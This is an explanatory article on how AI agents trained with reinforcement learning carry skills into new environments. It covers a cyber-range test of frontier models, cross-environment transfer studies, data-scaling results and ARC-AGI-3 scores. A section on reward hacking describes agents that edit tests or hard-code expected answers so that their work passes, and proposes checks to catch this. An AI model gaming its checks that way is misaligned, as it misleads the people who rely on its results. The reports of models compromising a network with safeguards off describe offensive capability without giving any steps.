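| A setup error gave the models extra access to internal systems, though no login credentials | Whether they could have broken in from outside |
| Automated protection was running, but no person or AI responded to the attack | Whether they could avoid or outpace an active defender |
| The network was small, with no cloud identity services, real users or ageing systems | Whether they would succeed on other kinds of network |
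| One Windows security feature was off, and the software updates dated from before September 2026 | Whether they could overcome fuller, more recent protection |
| The models' safeguards were off | Whether a member of the public could get the same help |

The lack of defenders matters a great deal in a 15-hour run, because a security team that noticed the attack after an hour could isolate machines or disable accounts, forcing the attacker to start again or find another route. The test cannot measure how often a team would notice.

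Repeating the test on the same network does not show how the agent's success rate varies between networks, because every run has the same context in the terms of a contextual MDP. If the runs are independent, 12 successes out of 12 give a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 100% for the true success rate, but only on this cyber range.

Some of the test conditions exaggerate the danger, but others may understate it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation, but also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the Institute regards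 the results as a lower limit on what the models can do. Larger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance might improve the results.

Zero Energy had no active defender, so the result doesn't show whether a trained one would have stopped the attack, but it does show how limited the usual training opponents are. The attackers in CAGE 2 follow scripts, and most of the defenders there lost more points when one script changed slightly. The Astra models, by contrast, formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools. Hicks and colleagues suggest training defenders against attackers based on language models, which would expose them to more varied behaviour.

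The Institute plans to test models starting both outside and inside the next version of Zero Energy, which would measure their ability to break in separately from their ability to spread once inside. To measure how much a trained defender helps, researchers would also need to run the same attackers on the same network with and without it.

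## Do language-model agents carry trained skills into new environments?

Most of the agents described so far began training with random parameters, so everything they learned came from their training environment. A language-model agent begins with a neural network that has already learned to predict a vast amount of text, in a stage called pretraining. Pretraining can therefore give the agent information about kitchens, online shops or web servers before reinforcement learning starts. Such information enabled a language model to win 95% of its attacks in NetSecGame without any training there.

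Text also gives very different environments a common interface. A CAGE 2 defender cannot run in another kind of simulator because its lists of inputs and actions are fixed. A language model can read a description of any situation and write a command in response. Researchers can therefore train an agent in an online shop and test it in a simulated house, although it may not do well there.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model on tasks that a program can score automatically, for instance by checking whether the agent bought the right item. A common algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model attempts each task several times and training compares the attempts:

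advantage of attempt i = (Rᵢ − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model attempts a task eight times and succeeds once, earning 1 for the success and 0 for each failure. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success has an advantage of 2.6 and each failure has an advantage of −0.4. Training makes the text of the successful attempt more likely. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The method therefore relies on pretraining to produce at least a few successes.

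### Training in one environment and testing in five

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using GRPO. Each model trained in one of five text environments and then attempted tasks in all five:

- In WebShop, the agent searches a simulated online shop for an item that fits a description.
- In SearchQA, it answers questions with the help of a search engine.
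- In TextCraft, it crafts items from the game Minecraft.
- In ALFWorld, it does household tasks, such as finding two knives and putting them in a drawer.
- In BabyAI, it moves through a grid world that lists the available actions at every step.

The table gives the 7B model's scores out of 100, averaged over eight attempts at each task.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average change elsewhere |
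|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the five | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

Training on WebShop added 57.9 points on WebShop and an average of 4.8 points in the other environments. Across all five environments, the average gain was 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 in the others. The 3B model gained 3.3 points in the others. Each test set had only 90 to 400 tasks, so a change of two or three points in a single result may be chance, but the difference between 41 and 3.4 is far too large to be chance.

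Transfer was much stronger within an environment than across environments. When the 7B model trained only on the easier WebShop tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. The harder tasks use the same commands and page layout as the easier ones, whereas a new environment changes both.

### Skill or familiarity with the format?

An agent that scores better in a new environment may have learned a skill that is useful in both the old and new environments. It may also have become used to the format of such tests, in which it reasons in words, issues one command and reads the reply. The BabyAI scores suggest that format matters. The 7B model's BabyAI score rose by 6 to 13 points, whichever of the other four environments it trained in. Shopping and crafting have little in common with walking through a grid, so practice at taking turns with an environment is a plausible explanation.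 Xi and colleagues instead attribute the gains to BabyAI requiring little background knowledge.

The gain on WebShop from training on SearchQA is better evidence of a transferred skill. At 18.5 points, it was almost twice the gain from training in any other environment. In one example, the original model pasted the entire instruction into the shop's search box and chose an item of the wrong kind. After training on SearchQA, the model searched for the key details and found the right item. The benefit was mostly one-way, as training on WebShop raised the SearchQA score by only 2 points.

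Training in one format can also hurt an agent's performance in another. Training on BabyAI cut the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the agent's dependence on BabyAI's list of available actions. In environments without such a list, it often failed to produce a valid action. If they are right, the agent learned a shortcut much like following the opponent's paddle in Pong. However, the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4, which does not fit the explanation. Retraining both models on BabyAI with the list hidden would test it directly.

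*PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained search agents on questions about a fictional world, then tested them on the same kind of question about other fictional worlds that shared no facts with any of their training data, including pretraining. The agents' scores followed much the same pattern in the new worlds. Qwen2.5 models also made more searches for harder questions, in both the old world and the new ones. The agents had therefore learned how to search and had not merely memorised answers. This shows a skill carrying over to new facts within a familiar format.

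### Training in several environments

Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model in one environment and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs of environments. On average, its score in the first environment fell by only 2 points during the second stage, but its TextCraft score fell by 9 points after training on SearchQA.

The paper concludes that models trained in one environment and then a second do at least as well in the second as models trained only there, but its detailed results support this less clearly. The two-stage model scored higher in 5 of the 20 pairs, and on average it scored 2.3 points lower. For example, a model trained on ALFWorld and then BabyAI scored 75.6 on BabyAI, compared with 88.8 for a model trained on BabyAI alone.

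Training in a second environment also added little to transfer. Averaged over the 20 pairs, the model gained 3.8 points in the three environments it had not trained in, compared with 3.4 points after training in one environment. The order of training sometimes made a large difference. The model scored 40.6 on TextCraft after training in BabyAI and then SearchQA, but 25.0 after the reverse order. Xi and colleagues suggest that the first order works better because BabyAI gives more detailed feedback and so is an easier place to start.

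Finally, they trained the model in all five environments, either one after another or with the tasks randomly mixed. Final scores were similar, although sequential training caused noticeably more forgetting in ALFWorld and SearchQA along the way. Mixed training is a practical way to prepare an agent for five known environments, but with none held out, it cannot show whether the agent's skills transfer to a new one.

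### The "generalization tax"

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found that training in one environment mostly lowered scores in others. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. They repeated each training run three times and averaged the scores of the last four saved versions of the model.

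The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so its scores there could hardly fall. Liu and colleagues therefore prepared two starting models. They trained one briefly with reinforcement learning on WebShop, and the other on expert demonstrations from SciWorld mixed with recorded attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. The table gives the second model's success rates before and after further training in one environment.

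| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | *Sokoban* | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| *Sokoban* | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

All twelve of Liu and colleagues' scores outside the training environment fell, whereas Xi and colleagues mostly found small gains. Part of the difference may be that Liu and colleagues' models had already practised in some of the test environments, so further training could erase what they had learned there. The two studies also used different families of models.

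The demonstrations helped the second starting model keep some skills when it was trained on another task. Training on *Sokoban* lowered the first model's WebShop score from 34.4% to 15.0%, but the second's only from 38.3% to 34.0%. The second model lost more of its skill at *Sokoban*, which the demonstrations did not cover. After training on WebShop, its *Sokoban* score fell from 14.1% to 9.0%, while the first model's stayed at about 13%.

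### Rich observations and long plans

Training in SciWorld and *Sokoban* did the least damage to other skills, and training in ALFWorld did the most. Liu and colleagues relate this to how much information the agent has to read in each environment and how complex the planning is. They measured the amount of information by the average length of an observation, and planning complexity by the average number of steps in an episode, counting every failure as 50 steps.

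| Training environment | Characters per observation | Steps per episode | Rank for preserving other skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 1 |
| *Sokoban* | 3,114 | 44.0 | 2 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 3 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 4 |

Realism seemed to matter less. Agents trained on the abstract puzzle Sokoban scored higher on SciWorld than agents trained on ALFWorld, even though ALFWorld's household tasks resemble SciWorld's laboratory tasks.

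Four environments are too few to establish either property as a cause. ALFWorld and SciWorld differ by only 1.5 steps per episode, and because failures count as 50 steps, the measure partly reflects how weak the model is in that environment. The models had also improved most in ALFWorld, and that larger improvement might itself have displaced other skills. To check this, Liu and colleagues trained on *Sokoban* for twice as long, until the improvement there exceeded ALFWorld's. The *Sokoban* model still ranked above the ALFWorld model overall, but its SciWorld score fell to 9.7%, about the same as the ALFWorld model's.

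They then changed one property directly by adding irrelevant content to the observations in half of the training episodes. They inserted sentences about extra objects, such as a rusty spoon, in ALFWorld and advertisements in WebShop. The tasks, actions and rewards stayed the same.

Across both starting models, adding the irrelevant content raised 11 of the 15 scores in environments outside training, compared with ordinary training, lowered three and left one unchanged. Scores fell by an average of 4.0 points after training instead of 6.8, but 14 of the 15 were still below those of the starting models.

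This is much better evidence than the ranking of four environments, because it compares the same environment with and without the extra text. But it does not fully isolate the effect of the amount of information, because the added text was random and so made the observations more varied as well as longer, as in domain randomisation. Adding the same paragraph to every observation would separate the two effects.

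Reasoning in words before each action also helped preserve other skills. After training on ALFWorld, the second starting model succeeded in 30.5% of WebShop tasks with reasoning and 1.0% without it. An engineer who tested only in the training environment could miss this benefit, because the first starting model did slightly better on ALFWorld without reasoning (77%) than with it (73%).

The format of the observations can determine whether a model learns. Llama made no meaningful progress on *Sokoban* when it received the puzzle as a grid of symbols, so Liu and colleagues had to list the coordinates of every wall, box and target instead.

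### Which kind of variety helps?

Two or five environments may simply be too few. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, used hundreds and asked which kind of variety improves agents most. They trained models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, programming, web and app tasks, and fitted a curve to the results:

L = K × D^(−α) + L_min

L is −log(success rate), so it falls as the agent improves. D is the amount of one kind of training data, K is a constant and L_min is the part of L that more of that data cannot remove. A larger exponent α means faster improvement as D grows. The last column of the table shows, for each exponent, the share of the removable part (L − L_min) that disappears when D doubles.

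| What increases | Example | α | Effect of doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content alone | A new bug report for the same software project | 0.07 | 5% |
| Attempts | More tries at the same tasks | 0.11 | 7% |
| Tasks | New kinds of request | 0.24–0.27 | 15–17% |
| Tools and rules | A testing program that reports results in another format | 0.28 | 18% |
| Worlds | A new software project, app or website | 0.44 | 26% |

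Training in additional environments helped agents generalise most. In programming, He and colleagues compared training on 64 variants of one project with training on eight variants of each of eight projects, with the same amount of training. Success on unfamiliar projects was 18.0% with one project and 26.1% with eight. Changing only the content within an environment added little, and new seeds for a Procgen game have a similar limit.

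When the training data included several worlds, varying the tools helped about as much as adding tasks. Mathematics had only one world, a server for running Python code, and there the exponent for tools and rules was 0.41. Changing the interface seems to matter most when nothing else about the environment varies. Each new interface variant costs about $4.10, compared with $0.18 for each new task, so He and colleagues find new tasks better value when several worlds are available.

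The best mixture also depends on the amount of data. Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, trained 849 models at Apple on tasks in up to 64 artificial apps. Concentrating the tasks in eight apps worked best when there were 64 to 512 tasks in total, but spreading them over all 64 apps worked best from 4,096 tasks upwards. Adding distracting data to the apps' databases also helped at larger scales, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' test of irrelevant content.

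These models transferred far better than Xi and colleagues' did. On the harder part of AppWorld, a benchmark with unfamiliar apps, training on the full collection raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score from 26.4% to 77.0%. But the models learned by imitating successful runs of a stronger model, not by reinforcement learning. AppWorld also resembles the training apps in format, since both have the agent complete tasks by calling an app's documented functions. On ASTRA-Bench, another set of unfamiliar tools, the same model's score rose only from 71.8% to 76.8%.

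Adding more environments eventually helps less. *EnvFactory* (2026), which combined imitation with reinforcement learning, found that performance improved more when the number of environments rose from 50 to 75 than from 75 to 85, perhaps because the later ones repeated similar tools and tasks.

A language model can also act as the simulator. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) used one to imitate about 4,000 environments, and agents trained in these simulations gained 4.3 and 7.1 points on two benchmarks. The gains were smaller when the simulating model lacked a detailed description of the starting situation.

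### Exploiting the scoring code

The program that scores a task is part of the training environment, so an agent can learn a shortcut that exploits it, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 point when a program passes a set of tests. It can earn the point by repairing the program, but also by editing the tests or writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

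GRPO can reinforce such a trick quickly. If one attempt in eight passes by editing the tests and the other seven fail, that attempt gets an advantage of 2.6, the same as a real solution would. The agent then uses the trick more often, but it is useless where the agent cannot edit the tests. The navigation agents that learned to slide along simulated walls failed in much the same way, though they exploited the simulator's physics rather than the scoring.

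Szot and colleagues check every scoring program before using it. The program must reject the starting state of the app and accept the result of a reference solution. This removes programs that always pass or never pass, but not those that accept wrong results along with the right one. For the task "buy a red mug", a program that tests only whether an order contains a mug would pass both checks, then reward an agent for buying a blue one.

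Testing the scoring program on near misses, such as an order for a blue mug, would expose this fault. Engineers can also score the agent with a second, stricter program that isn't used in training. If the training score rises but the second score does not, the agent has probably learned to satisfy the first program without doing the task. Adding more environments helps only if their scoring programs have different faults, since an agent can use the same trick wherever a fault recurs.

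### ARC-AGI-3

The models in these studies are small by the standards of 2026. The largest models have made rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games.

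The score depends on how many actions a player needs. At the launch in March 2026, the formula for each level was

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If a person needs 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model scores 1%. A total below 1% could therefore include levels that the model completed slowly.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
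|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The May figure comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The human standard may have become easier since then. The Decoder describes it as the second-best of ten first-time players, while ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* uses the median player who completed the level. This cannot explain the rise, because if the median player needed 1.5 times as many actions as the second-best, scores would rise by a factor of at most 2.25.

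### One model, two setups

The standard setup keeps only the model's own notes from earlier turns. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarises the conversation when it becomes too long.

With the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the adapted setup, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of reasoning. The model and the games were the same, so the difference comes from the setup.

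Part of the difference in scores may come from familiarity. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, which concerns the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, explains that the company trains its models with their reasoning retained and long conversations summarised. The standard setup is therefore itself a new environment for these models. But it also discards information that would help any player, so even a model trained with it would probably lose some performance. Researchers could separate the two causes by training a model under the standard setup and measuring how much of the difference remained.

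Other setups contain help with particular games. The Decoder reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with hand-built software and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize's description of the OpenAI setup includes only general ways of managing memory, so hints about the games do not explain the 100% score.

### How far did the skill transfer?

GPT-6 Astra showed that a language model can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it. In the adapted setup, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It kept compact notes on the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and its plans. It also successfully attacked an unfamiliar cyber range, which is evidence that the ability extends beyond small puzzles.

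How far these skills transferred is unknown, because OpenAI has not published the training data. A model could score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 after training on thousands of similar puzzle games, or after training mainly on programming and office work. The skills would have transferred much further in the second case, because in the first each new game would be like a new level of a familiar one.

Work aimed at ARC-AGI-3 can raise scores on it. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the competition's winning team reached 72.56% with an open-source system that runs offline. Skill at related puzzles is evidently not enough to score well. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, which poses visual puzzles without interaction, but at 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. By November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all scored above 97% on ARC-AGI-3. Broad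 improvements at all three companies or preparation for a well-known test could explain this.

ARC Prize also points out that, unlike most work outside a simulator, the games have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance. Its published scores are for finished models, so they don't show how much pretraining contributed and how much reinforcement learning added. Xi and colleagues could measure what reinforcement learning added because they tested the same model before and after training. Doing the same for a frontier model would require its developer to release scores from before reinforcement learning and a list of the environments used in training.
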